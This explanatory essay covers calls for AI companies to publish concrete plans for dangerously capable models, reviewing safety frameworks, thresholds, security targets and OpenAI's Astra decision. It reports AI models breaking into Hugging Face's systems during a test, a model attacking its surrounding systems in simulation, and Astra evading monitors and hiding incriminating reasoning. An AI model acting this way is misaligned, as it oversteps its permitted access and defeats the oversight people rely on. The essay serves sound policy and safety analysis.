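# The demand that AI companies publish concrete plans for dangerously capable models

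## What critics ask AI companies to publish, and how the request arose

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a few other companies that build general-purpose AI models say openly that some of the models' abilities could help cause a catastrophe. A model that can guide a student through a difficult laboratory procedure, for example, may also be able to guide someone who wants to make a biological weapon. People in the field call an ability a dangerous capability if it could lead to catastrophe without safeguards, such as software that blocks harmful answers or security that keeps thieves from copying the model. Since 2022, several researchers who worry about these risks have asked the companies to say publicly, in some detail, what they will do once their models are dangerous. These researchers object to promises to work out safeguards later.

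The demand is based on a distinction that Zach Stein-Perlman drew in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025). Stein-Perlman is a researcher who ran AI Lab Watch, a website that scored AI companies on safety, from April 2024 to September 2025. He wrote that a company can show either that a model lacks dangerous capabilities or that the model is safe even if it has them.

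A company only has to test a model to show that it lacks a dangerous capability. If the model cannot do the things a weapon-maker would need help with, the quality of the company's safeguards hardly matters. But the result applies only to that model. Companies train each new model to be better at biology, programming and research because those skills are useful, and the same skills make it more dangerous. Eventually a model does too well on the tests for anyone to call it harmless.

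By August 2025, four AI companies held that their best models might substantially help extremists, though not states, to make biological weapons. Anthropic said in May that it could no longer rule out dangerous capabilities in Claude Opus 4. OpenAI said the same of ChatGPT Agent in July. Google DeepMind followed in August with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, as did xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, with Grok 4, which it had released in July. Stein-Perlman thinks these admissions came late. Leading models already outperformed almost all expert virologists on questions from the experts' own specialties on the Virology Capabilities Test, and he had argued that the companies never showed the previous generation of models to be harmless either.

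From then on the companies' case for safety rested on their safeguards, which is what he means by "load-bearing". To guard against an extremist seeking a biological weapon, a company must stop people from getting dangerous help through its own service, where it controls the model, and from getting hold of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can easily switch the safeguards off. To judge whether these protections work, outsiders need to know what the safeguards are and how well they stand up to attack, since they can learn little about this from tests of the model's ability.

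Stein-Perlman regards these as the easy problems. The hard ones, which he calls largely open, are theft of the weights by a state and misalignment, meaning a model that pursues goals its developer did not intend. Critics can ask to see the safeguards for a model already on sale, but if nobody has built the safeguards for a future model yet, the company can only show them a plan.

### Safety frameworks and thresholds

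AI companies already publish something similar, called a safety framework. It is a company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it will look for, how it will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company piloted a framework that September. In May 2024 sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish one, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had done so by December 2025. Three of the frameworks come up repeatedly in this debate: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

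In a typical framework, the company starts from a threat model, a plausible path from the AI model to a disaster, such as a novice getting expert help with a pathogen. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which it says it will respond with stronger measures. It tests its models against the threshold, usually during training and before release. If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards to match. If the company cannot do so, it is supposed to stop. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight.

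The thresholds describe what a model could help someone do. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which METR quotes, had two for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached the lower one if it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them, and the higher one if it could substantially advance the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. OpenAI also has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, and OpenAI then requires safeguards before release. A model reaches "Critical" if it could, for instance, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development.

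Once a model crosses a threshold, the company has to base its argument on its safeguards instead of its tests. Critics and companies disagree mainly about how much a framework should include about models above the threshold. *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025), a guide on the website AISafety.info, presents the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the companies' safety plans, but the people who ask for concrete plans think most of the plan is still missing.

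California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write a framework, follow it and publish it on their websites, including how they define their thresholds. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model in question has not yet reached. Because these companies are already committed to having frameworks, their critics need only ask for more detail.

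### The challenge of December 2022

The request predates the frameworks, going back at least to December 2022, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to announce a plan. Both were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from advanced AI. Their colleague Rob Bensinger wrote up the challenge on the Effective Altruism Forum. OpenAI had recently published a post, "Our approach to alignment research", on how it meant to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with the approach, which they summed up as using relatively unaligned AI to align AI, but they praised OpenAI for having a plan and saying what it was.

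They addressed Anthropic and DeepMind because these were the other major organisations trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people in all areas, while professing concern about human extinction. Each was to write up a plan "in some form" and announce it as its current plan for alignment. The plan could branch where a company expected to settle some crucial uncertainty later, and the company could publish it "with sensitive parts fuzzed out". Bensinger accepted that a company might be vague to avoid giving away insights into how to build more capable AI, or to avoid spoiling a good but strange idea by explaining it too briefly in public. The challenge had no deadline, and the plan only had to be much more concrete than building AGI first and trusting that the builders would then be especially careful.

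Yudkowsky's impression at the time was that, unlike OpenAI, neither company had any plan, even a secret one. Some readers criticised MIRI for not showing the companies a draft first. One of them suspected that people at both companies had done more than a little strategic thinking, but found it easier to believe that they had no agreed view or no clearly written document. Bensinger offered to publicise any reply that proved MIRI wrong. The exchange shows that outsiders in 2022 could not tell whether a company had given the problem no thought or had thought hard about it without writing anything down.

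The 2022 request concerned only alignment. After the first frameworks came out in 2023, critics could work from published thresholds, and they widened their requests to include security, misuse and the use of AI inside the companies.

### AI Lab Watch and the request to responsible companies

Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch on 30 April 2024. He had listed things AI companies could do to improve safety and, working alone and without funding, scored the leading companies on them. In May 2025 he replaced the scorecard with a new one, and he wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025) that he had redone the content from scratch. He saw the new scorecard mostly as a collection of information and did not "feel great about the numbers". When readers asked why the site then displayed so many numbers, he answered that they were much better than any existing substitute.

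That month he also announced a companion site on the companies' tests for dangerous capabilities. In *I made a new safety scorecard* (2025) he said he tentatively planned to extend it to safeguards and to safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a particular use of a particular model is safe. His reason was that a company had just said that safety depended on its safeguards.

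His fullest statement of what companies should do is *What AI companies should do* (21 October 2024). He described it in the subtitle as "rough ideas" and called it incomplete. He addressed it to responsible companies and asked them to act without waiting for rivals, because he thought the gain in safety was worth the loss in competitiveness. He asked other companies mainly to be transparent and to become responsible.

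The post is mostly about what companies should do, but part of it covers what they should publish. The request closest to a call for concrete plans is about AGI, which he defines as AI that can make top human scientists obsolete. He says a company should have a "clear, good plan" for what it will do once it has built such a system, beyond making the system itself safe. The plan should cover what the company will use the system for, what further AI it will develop, and what governments and other companies will be doing meanwhile. A footnote adds that the real goal is a playbook, which also covers what happens if the plan's assumptions fail. A company should prepare this now and publish the basic plan, "unless doing so would be costly or undermine the plan".

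That exception is wide. The part about undermining makes sense, because a plan to win over a government or keep ahead of a rival might well fail if everyone could read it. The part about cost is vaguer, since Stein-Perlman does not say how much cost is too much, and only the company can judge.

He was more definite about security. He wanted companies to be able to put extreme security in place within about three months, before the theft of their weights would be very bad. By extreme security he meant enough to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. He suggested that putting it in place should require at most $10 billion, then $10 billion a year, and a 75% slowdown in research. He thought AI able to speed up AI research massively might arrive as early as 2027, so companies should plan to be ready before then. As of December 2026, that leaves them less than a month.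 He asked for little of this to be made public. A company should explain and justify its high-level security goals and "maybe" publish some supporting evidence, such as a summary by the outside experts it hires to attack its systems, with sensitive details removed.

In the post, Stein-Perlman also wrote that by the time AI can triple the pace of research and development, a company should show its risk assessments and deployment plans to external auditors, who would publish summaries with an overall estimate of the risk. He was unsure about this request, because a company that did it alone might achieve little. He wanted companies to describe a plausible worst outcome from AI and say how likely they think such outcomes are. If a company catches a model scheming (behaving well while secretly working around the safety measures), he wrote, the company should "tell everyone".

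### Hobbhahn's call, and the request since

Three months later, Marius Hobbhahn went further and asked every company trying to build AGI, whether or not it counts as responsible, to publish its "detailed plans (minus secret information)". Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, but he wrote *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025) in a personal capacity. He wanted people in government, universities and campaign groups to be able to look for weak points in the plans and suggest something better. He thought the existing safety frameworks were a great step in the right direction but not detailed enough.

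He made an exception only for secrecy. Under his wording, a company could not withhold a plan merely because publishing it was expensive or embarrassing, though it would still decide for itself what is secret. He also set no date for publication, but his forecast made the request urgent. His median forecast was that by 2027 an AI could replace a top researcher at an AI company with no loss of ability, and he thought models were becoming capable enough that acting without a clear plan would be irresponsible.

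Hobbhahn also considered what he would propose if a company said that it fully expected to build AGI by 2027 and would carry out whatever plan he gave it, as long as the plan delayed it by no more than three months. He wanted to have the best possible answer ready but did not think that he or anyone else had one. He offered a draft, which he called a low-effort attempt, invited others to do better, and suggested that a funder put up a prize for the best plan. A company could fairly reply that its critics were asking for a document they could not yet write themselves. Hobbhahn would probably agree, since he wanted the plans public partly so that outsiders could help improve them.

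By August 2025, when Stein-Perlman wrote about load-bearing safeguards, four companies had conceded that their models might be dangerous, and he could compare their plans for later safeguards with what they were already doing. He wrote that Anthropic's stated aim of protecting its weights against states was not really "better than 'trust us'" without more of a plan. He found Google DeepMind's plan for misalignment good in the abstract but not credible without more detail or openness. He asked companies that find the strongest security too costly to protect their weights substantially better than their rivals do, prepare to prove it, say publicly that security is bad because everyone is rushing, and try to coordinate with the others on doing better.

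Stein-Perlman has not maintained AI Lab Watch since September 2025, and he appears to have published no new post on company plans in 2026. His later posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, as of March 2026, were about political donations and the taxation of gifts. In his profile on the forum LessWrong, as of September 2026, he describes his work as research on priorities for philanthropy concerned with the long-term future. His recent comments there are mostly about donations and particular events, including the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

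## What separates a concrete plan from a promise

Stein-Perlman complained in August 2025 that a company's stated aim was hardly better than "trust us". He had already described what would be better when he criticized the first safety frameworks from Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Amazon, published that February around the time of an AI summit in Paris. He thought them all vague and weak, and explained why by dividing a framework into four parts: capability thresholds, a way of testing whether a model has reached them, a response if it has, and a way for outsiders to hold the company to account.

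A company can address all of these and still do nothing differently. Stein-Perlman imagined a "maximally lazy" policy, which a company writes only to have something that looks like a framework. The thresholds are vague or extremely high. The company does not specify its tests, or it picks poor ones. Its response amounts to "we will make it safe", and nobody outside the company can check. He thought such a policy would be little better than a bare promise to release AI safely, and that the new frameworks were basically like that.

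A plan is concrete if an outsider can later tell whether the company carried it out. This requires the company to state what will trigger its response, what the response will be, and how anyone would know if the response was inadequate.

### Vague and specific wording

Amazon's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is reached when a model gives a non-expert "material uplift" in making and using such a weapon, meaning help beyond what other public sources offer. Two honest testers could disagree about whether the same results show material uplift. Amazon mentions controlled trials that compare people who have the model with people who don't, so it could say how large a difference would count as material. Stein-Perlman accepts that it is hard to turn thresholds into test results, but he wants the thresholds to be at least low enough that the company responds before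 its model can enable a catastrophe.

Companies also often promise "state-of-the-art" testing, but almost any test could fit that description. A more concrete policy specifies which tests the company will run, when it will run them, and how hard testers will try to bring out the model's full ability, because a dangerous model can score as safe if they don't try hard enough.

A promise to respond with "appropriate safeguards" is vague. Stein-Perlman wanted companies to say how they would know that their safeguards were good enough. He suggested that a company have a skilled red team, people whose job is to attack the model, try to get dangerous help from it with the safeguards in place. The safeguards pass if the team fails, or if getting the help takes so much work that the model makes doing harm no easier.

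Most companies promise that senior staff will review the results, but this gives outsiders nothing to check. Stein-Perlman asked companies to publish enough about their tests for others to judge them. He also wanted an external auditor to comment publicly on whether the policy is adequate and whether the company has good reasons for what it keeps secret.

### The policies of February 2025 and their revisions

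Stein-Perlman's verdicts on the four companies are 22 months old, and three have since revised their policies. He criticised Microsoft for not saying which tests it would use and for giving "Further review and mitigations required" as its response to dangerous capabilities. Microsoft's revised *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) still has those words beside every high and critical threshold. Some of the thresholds are fairly specific. A model counts as high-risk for autonomy if, for example, it can do a range of tasks that would take a person several days. Microsoft also promises to test a model again after adding safeguards, and to pause development and deployment if it cannot reduce the risk enough. The framework now covers loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down, but Microsoft has set no threshold for this and is still researching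 how to test for it.

xAI's policy was a draft for future models that it had not begun to develop. Stein-Perlman first wrote that its thresholds did not exist yet. A reader objected that they were entirely concrete, and he conceded that this was mostly right: xAI had given examples of tests with numerical limits, and the limits seemed reasonably low. He still worried that a model trained to refuse dangerous questions could easily pass such a test, although a determined attacker could get past the refusals.

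In the December 2025 version of its framework, xAI (2025) set two numerical conditions for release. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate had to be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Anyone who saw the scores could tell whether a model had passed, although a model could pass while lying in almost half the cases. xAI said it planned to add more thresholds, but when xAI (2026) revised the framework on 30 June, it dropped both numbers. It now promises to proceed only if it judges, from the evidence as a whole, that the risks are "acceptable". The new version covers more kinds of risk and commits xAI to a full assessment at least once a year, but an outsider can no longer tell what result would stop a release.

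Meta's revision is harder to judge. In 2025 Stein-Perlman found its thresholds high and vague and saw no accountability, though he gave Meta credit for suggesting that it would not release the weights of a dangerous model. Meta has since updated its framework and, according to Fortune (2026), followed it when testing Muse Spark, a model launched in April 2026. Meta calls the new version more rigorous, which is true in some ways. One of the dangers listed in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is a model that finds and exploits flaws in popular software that a team of experts would need at least a month to find. Meta also names the two officials who decide on releases and promises to publish a report on its tests, safeguards and reasons with each major release, as it has done for Muse Spark.

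Meta's wording on the most dangerous models has become looser. In an earlier version, Meta wrote that "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk. Meta now says it will continue development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". This might still mean stopping, but Meta decides what is acceptable.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reached a similar view of five companies, including Meta and xAI. It found that the latest frameworks were fuller than before but still had "weak teeth", since some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear decision-makers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses a much finer measure than Stein-Perlman's four parts, with 65 weighted criteria adapted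 partly from nuclear power, aviation and finance.

Amazon promised to revisit its framework at least once a year but appears never to have published a new version. In January 2026, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues at Amazon (2026) were still using the framework to test the company's Nova 2.0 Lite model.

### One promise rewritten

If a model reaches one of Amazon's thresholds, the company says it "will implement a set of Safety Measures and Security Measures". The safety measures are meant to keep users from using the dangerous capability, and the security measures are meant to protect the model's weights. Amazon lists measures it already uses, such as filters on users' prompts and the model's answers. It also promises to test the model again with the safeguards in place, and not to release it if they are inadequate. But it does not say which measures a dangerous model would need or what test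 result would count as inadequate, and its own senior leaders approve the release.

Suppose Amazon released a dangerous model behind a weak filter. It would have implemented a set of measures and judged them appropriate, so nobody could show that it had broken its promise. A concrete version might read like this, with figures that are only illustrative:

> We will run a controlled trial in which novices attempt a harmless laboratory task. If those using the model succeed at least 20% more often than those using only the internet, we will offer the model only through our own service, with a filter on every question and answer about biology. Before release, outside specialists will spend 300 hours trying to get past the filter. If they get a full answer to any of ten test questions, we will fix the filter and delay the model's release until a new team has tried and failed. An independent auditor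 will see all the results and publish a summary within 30 days.

This version gives critics more definite claims to dispute than the original wording did. They could object to almost every figure in it. A real attacker might spend more than 300 hours, for example, and success at a harmless task might be a poor predictor of success with a weapon.

The new wording would also determine whether Amazon may release a model's weights. Amazon introduced Ergo, a model whose weights anyone can download, on 1 December 2026 (Amazon, 2026). Amazon cannot filter what people do with a copy on their own computers. The existing framework permits such a release if Amazon judges that the model is below all its thresholds. Under the rewritten promise, an auditor could compare the trial result with the 20% limit and say publicly whether the release was allowed.

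### A security target with numbers

Stein-Perlman's request for extreme security in *What AI companies should do* is easier to check than most of what the companies have written, because he set limits on the time (three months), the cost ($10 billion, then $10 billion a year) and the slowdown in research (75%). He asked companies only to be ready to implement it, since it is expensive and he thought it was not yet necessary. But a company can easily claim to be ready, because there may be little to inspect until it needs the security.

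The three-month limit lets inspectors check a company's progress now. Stein-Perlman expects extreme security to require physical changes to data centres, and a company cannot fit a year of building work into the last three months. If the work has not started, an inspector can already say that the company will miss the target. He therefore advised companies to begin with physical work, since AI will be able to help with much of the rest later.

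A cost limit lets outside engineers check whether a company is ready to secure its weights. If they estimate a cost above the limit, such as $30 billion, the company is not ready. Without a limit, any rich company could truthfully say that it would be able to secure its weights if it spent enough.

A 75% slowdown means three months' research would take a year. Stein-Perlman included this limit because a company could otherwise plan to secure its weights by nearly stopping work, which he did not count as being ready. A company could check its estimate by having one team work under the restrictions for a few weeks and measuring how much less it got done.

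These figures do not show that the security would keep out a state. To show that, a company would need skilled people to try to break in, and even they might have fewer resources than an intelligence agency. Stein-Perlman gave the numbers as examples and did not explain how he chose them. A company could reasonably propose different ones, as long as it published them before it was due to meet them.

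### How a plan differs from similar documents

An if-then commitment is a promise of the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y". It appeals partly because people who disagree about when the warning signs will appear can still agree on how to respond. But it may leave out the work a company has to do beforehand. Stein-Perlman considered a commitment not to create a very dangerous model until its weights would be secure. He worried that a company might get close to building such a model with its security years behind what was needed, and would then have to proceed unsafely or pause while less scrupulous rivals continued. He wanted companies to make if-then commitments and start the security work immediately.

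A company usually makes its safety case later, when it has a model to test. In its plan, the company can specify what the safety case will have to show and what it will do if it cannot make one.

Companies sometimes offer their research agendas as plans. A research agenda lists problems that researchers hope to solve, and they can follow it for years without solving any of them. A plan also has to cover what the company will do with its models if the research fails.

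A playbook is more useful than a simple plan when things go wrong, but it is harder to enforce. If a company may choose among ten responses depending on how it reads the situation, outsiders will struggle to show that it chose wrongly. So a company could publish a few firm commitments and keep a longer playbook for everything else.

### Three plans by outsiders

Stein-Perlman, Josh Clymer and Marius Hobbhahn have each sketched what a company should do as its models approach and exceed human ability. All three sketches are about goals and priorities, and none is specific enough to pass the tests above.

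Stein-Perlman's outline, which he says he took largely from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, begins when a company has AI that can replace top human scientists. The company should make this AI trustworthy enough that people can safely defer to it on hard questions, including what to do about AI, before anyone builds something much smarter. He assumes this will take five to ten years. To get that time, the company would inform the US government and persuade it to stop everyone from building vastly superhuman AI for a while. The new AI would give the United States more to offer countries that accept the limits and more ways to pressure those that refuse.

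He contrasts this with a plan to solve AI safety completely and then hand control to some democratic process. He rejects that plan because solving safety will probably take years longer than building superhuman AI, and someone else would build it in the meantime. His own outline depends heavily on the government, but he does not say what the company should do if the government refuses. He would presumably want that in the playbook he asks companies to write.

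*Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (Clymer, 2025) sets out a plan for a fictional company, Magma, which is within a few months of the leading developers and cares only about preventing a takeover by AI or by a small group of people. Clymer thinks Magma could end up in one of three situations. Its AI could replace its human researchers, the leading companies could agree on a long pause, or Magma could slow down alone and let its rivals overtake it, which he calls "self-destruction". Until then, Magma tries to make its own AI safer, reduce the risks from other companies' AI, and get access to more powerful AI that can help with both.

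These goals compete for money and staff, so much of the plan is about priorities. Until AI makes AI software research about three times faster, Clymer wants Magma to advance as fast as it can and accept almost no delay for safety, perhaps 5%. It should spend most of its safety budget preparing for later models, above all by warning people about the risks, getting ready to use AI for safety research, and preparing extreme security. He admits that this sounds reckless, but argues that models before that point probably cannot cause an extreme catastrophe and that rivals would be unlikely to slow down if Magma did. He adds that better models would bring Magma money, computing power and influence.

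After that point, Magma should join a pause whenever one could work. If none is likely, it should stay in the race as long as it is among the leaders. If it is about to fall decisively behind, it should put far more of its resources into safety and possibly stop improving its models altogether. Clymer holds the last two rules only weakly and calls the threefold figure fairly arbitrary, although much of the plan depends on it. Some readers were also unsure about self-destruction. One thought rivals would ignore a trailing company that shut down, and another replied that the company should instead spend all its remaining resources on safety. Clymer called the plan a "rough-and-ready playbook" and did not intend it to be enforceable.

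In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn starts from two things he thinks companies must achieve to avoid catastrophe. By the time an AI can replace a top researcher, its weights must be protected to at least the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Companies must also ensure that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research is not successfully scheming, because people will rely on its work to make later systems safe. He assumes there will be no scientific breakthroughs and no agreement to stop racing.

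He sorts the work into two layers. The first is what he considers indispensable: keeping models' reasoning readable, monitoring what they do, limiting the damage they could cause if they were scheming, understanding scheming better, improving the tests, and strengthening security. He suggests that companies should be willing to pay up to twice the cost for readable reasoning in ordinary uses, and up to five times in high-stakes ones. But he points out that a company that refuses to wait more than three months might also refuse to pay this.

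The second layer includes better training methods, more basic research, a culture that puts safety first, and openness about the company's plans. So even Hobbhahn, who asked every company to publish its plans, ranks publication below the safeguards. He also wants a company to share its plans with its decision-makers first, then outside experts, and then the public.

One reader pointed out that Hobbhahn assumes governments will not act in time, and so leaves out work that might get them to act, such as explaining the risks to senior officials and drafting proposals for them to use in a crisis. In Stein-Perlman's outline, persuading the government is the main way to gain time. A company that published its plan would have to say whether it was counting on the government to act.

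## What companies have published, and what they did at their thresholds

By the summer of 2025 most of the leading AI companies had published safety frameworks, but Stein-Perlman gave them little credit for planning in his scorecard on AI Lab Watch. He wanted companies to plan for dangerous capabilities arriving soon and for safety being hard, and to cover both how they would make their models safe and how they would use them to make the world safer. On 13 July 2025, Google DeepMind scored 26% for planning, Anthropic 14% and Microsoft 1%. OpenAI, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek scored zero.

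Planning carried only 6% of the weight in a company's total score. Anthropic had the highest total, 27%, and 0.84 of those 27 points came from planning. Anthropic earned about 21 of them by testing its models for danger and helping other people's safety research. Stein-Perlman weighted each category by its importance at the time and by how informative his criteria were about it, so the low weight does not necessarily mean he thought planning unimportant. The scores are one person's judgement, and he endorsed the site's words more than its numbers.

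Companies also did badly on the two problems he considers hardest. None scored more than 5% for preparing extreme security, or more than 8% for preparing for models that scheme.

### Plans for theft and misalignment

A month later, in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman reviewed four companies' stated plans for more dangerous models. He looked mainly at theft of the weights and at misalignment, because he expected the companies to keep preventing misuse of their own services in much the same way, by filtering harmful answers. For theft, he used RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5. He thought the models of the time needed SL3, because criminals might steal the weights and publish them. He thought only SL5, meant to withstand the most capable states, would give real assurance, but that even a careful company shouldn't go that far alone while less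 careful rivals were putting it under pressure to move quickly.

The companies' plans, as he read them in August 2025, were these:

| Company | Future security of the weights | Future response to misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Keep states from stealing the weights by the time AI dramatically speeds up AI development | Write a case that the risks are acceptable, once AI can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher |
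| Google DeepMind | Reach SL4 for AI that can fully automate AI research at a competitive cost | A good plan in the abstract, with little detail |
| OpenAI | Write a stricter standard later | Add safeguards against a misaligned model, with an ambiguous trigger |
| xAI | Nothing stated | Measure lying and flattery, then train or prompt the model to be more honest if necessary |

Anthropic was the only one of the four that aimed to secure its model weights against states. Stein-Perlman doubted that it or any of the others would have the security in time. Timing matters because a company whose AI greatly speeds up research has time to work on safety only while its rivals lack the same AI. If a state can copy the weights immediately, the company loses that time. By this reasoning, DeepMind's trigger came late, because it required AI that could do all of the research, and AI would probably speed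 up research a great deal before then. Google DeepMind (2025) revised its framework that September, adding more on how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and introduced a further set of capability levels in April 2026.

On misalignment, Anthropic had a fairly clear trigger but had not said what would count as an adequate response. It had promised in an earlier version of its policy to specify the requirements more precisely when its models reached a checkpoint based on software tasks of two to eight hours. By August 2025 it had listed the kinds of evidence it would present, such as evidence about the model's abilities and the monitoring in place, but had not said how strong that evidence had to be. Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic was doing some good work on the problem and could have written a somewhat more convincing plan than the one it published.

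OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company defend a model by arguing that the model cannot act on its own, that it reliably applies human values or follows instructions, that overseers will catch harmful actions, or that it lacks the access it would need to do harm. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman objected that OpenAI had not said which of these arguments would be enough or how sure it had to be. He also thought OpenAI relied too much on tests of behaviour, because a scheming model could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none occurred during testing. He similarly thought xAI's plan would miss any model that schemed subtly.

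All of these companies except xAI had also reserved the right to do less if their rivals did less. OpenAI would first have to confirm that another developer had released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than that developer. Anthropic said it would acknowledge the overall danger and put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate. DeepMind wrote only that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Outsiders could check whether OpenAI or Anthropic had made the promised announcement, but they would have much more trouble telling whether DeepMind had used its exception.

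### Anthropic's security standard in May 2025

Anthropic was the first of the four companies to have to meet one of its own standards for a dangerous model. When it could no longer rule out dangerous biological capabilities in Claude Opus 4, its policy required stronger protection for the model's weights. Anthropic said it was "highly protected" against most attackers, including organised cybercrime groups and corporate espionage teams. Stein-Perlman thought that level of protection was adequate for the models of the time, if the claim was true.

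But Anthropic had changed the standard just before having to meet it. The new version excluded insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Stein-Perlman thought this probably covered many employees. The change also weakened the protection against outsiders, because a criminal group that cannot break into Anthropic's servers directly may be able to hack an employee who has access. He presumed that Anthropic made the change because it could not meet the old standard, though the old standard may simply have been unrealistic.

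Critics noticed the change because Anthropic had published its standard, which let them compare the old wording with the new. But publication did not stop Anthropic from relaxing the standard just as it was about to matter. A firmer promise would also have restricted amendments, for instance by requiring Anthropic to announce any weakening six months before it took effect.

The other three companies gave outsiders less to check. OpenAI wrote that it had "sufficiently minimized" the risk of theft, without saying which attackers it meant, and Stein-Perlman guessed that its security was slightly above SL2. DeepMind claimed SL2, and Stein-Perlman believed the claim but thought that level of security was too low. xAI claimed that a motivated non-state attacker could not steal its critical model information. He found this very implausible, and noted that on the day xAI made the claim, news broke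 that it had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with its chatbot.

### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

OpenAI faced a harder case in August 2026 with a model called Astra. Under the 2025 framework, a model has Critical cybersecurity capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

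OpenAI had said much less about its response. It would "halt further development" until it had specified the safeguards and security that a Critical model needs. In April 2025 it had no such model, and it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before it had one. Stein-Perlman pointed out at the time that OpenAI had not yet worked out what it would do at the Critical level. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

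That July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research computers, then gradually let the work resume under stricter controls. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused any work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring the model's reasoning for risky actions wherever Astra was acting as an agent.

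OpenAI gave a fuller account eleven days later in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, as were many smaller jobs involving Astra. One new rule gives staff 30 minutes to establish that an automated monitor's most serious kind of alarm is false. Otherwise, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

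OpenAI also said it would revise the Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was already rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023. The company had expected to finish an update before any model reached the Critical level, but it was still working on one when it had a model that might already have reached that level.

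It restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first announcement, and initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on when the promise applied. If it applied from 7 August, OpenAI should have stopped developing Astra until it had specified what a Critical model needed, but some training and testing continued under the stricter controls. OpenAI can reply that it had not yet determined that Astra was Critical. If OpenAI only forecasts that a model will become Critical, the framework requires extra safeguards during development, which OpenAI had added. By the time it formally determined that Astra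 was Critical, it considered the safeguards adequate, so the promise would not have required a halt. OpenAI did pause for two weeks, but it later explained that it had begun the pause in response to the Hugging Face break-in, so the pause does not settle whether it kept the promise.

OpenAI was cautious in deciding that Astra had crossed the threshold. Its own experts got Astra to break into a well-protected browser and to take full control of a well-protected operating system. Irregular, an outside security firm, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and a company that wanted to release the model sooner could have cited that result to argue that Astra had not crossed the threshold.

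OpenAI was less definite about what would make the safeguards good enough. In *Path to Astra* it wrote that they must "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing the most dangerous attacks, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes by itself. It did not say how many attempts could succeed before the safeguards failed this standard. It did publish a good deal of evidence, much of it in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report it issued with the model:

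- Astra refused 91.5% of requests written to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This was a test of the model alone, without the filters that OpenAI puts around it.
- Four outside companies tried to get past the full set of safeguards and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new ways to get help with attacks, and it added protections against them.
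- In a simulation based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests when its usual safeguards were off. Astra never did.
- Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage, and it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning.

This is far more than most companies had published about their safeguards a year earlier. Outsiders can use it to argue about whether Astra was safe to release, but not to show that Astra failed, because OpenAI had set no pass mark in advance. The results are also mixed. OpenAI relies on monitoring as a second layer of protection in case the model misbehaves, and the monitors had become easier to evade.

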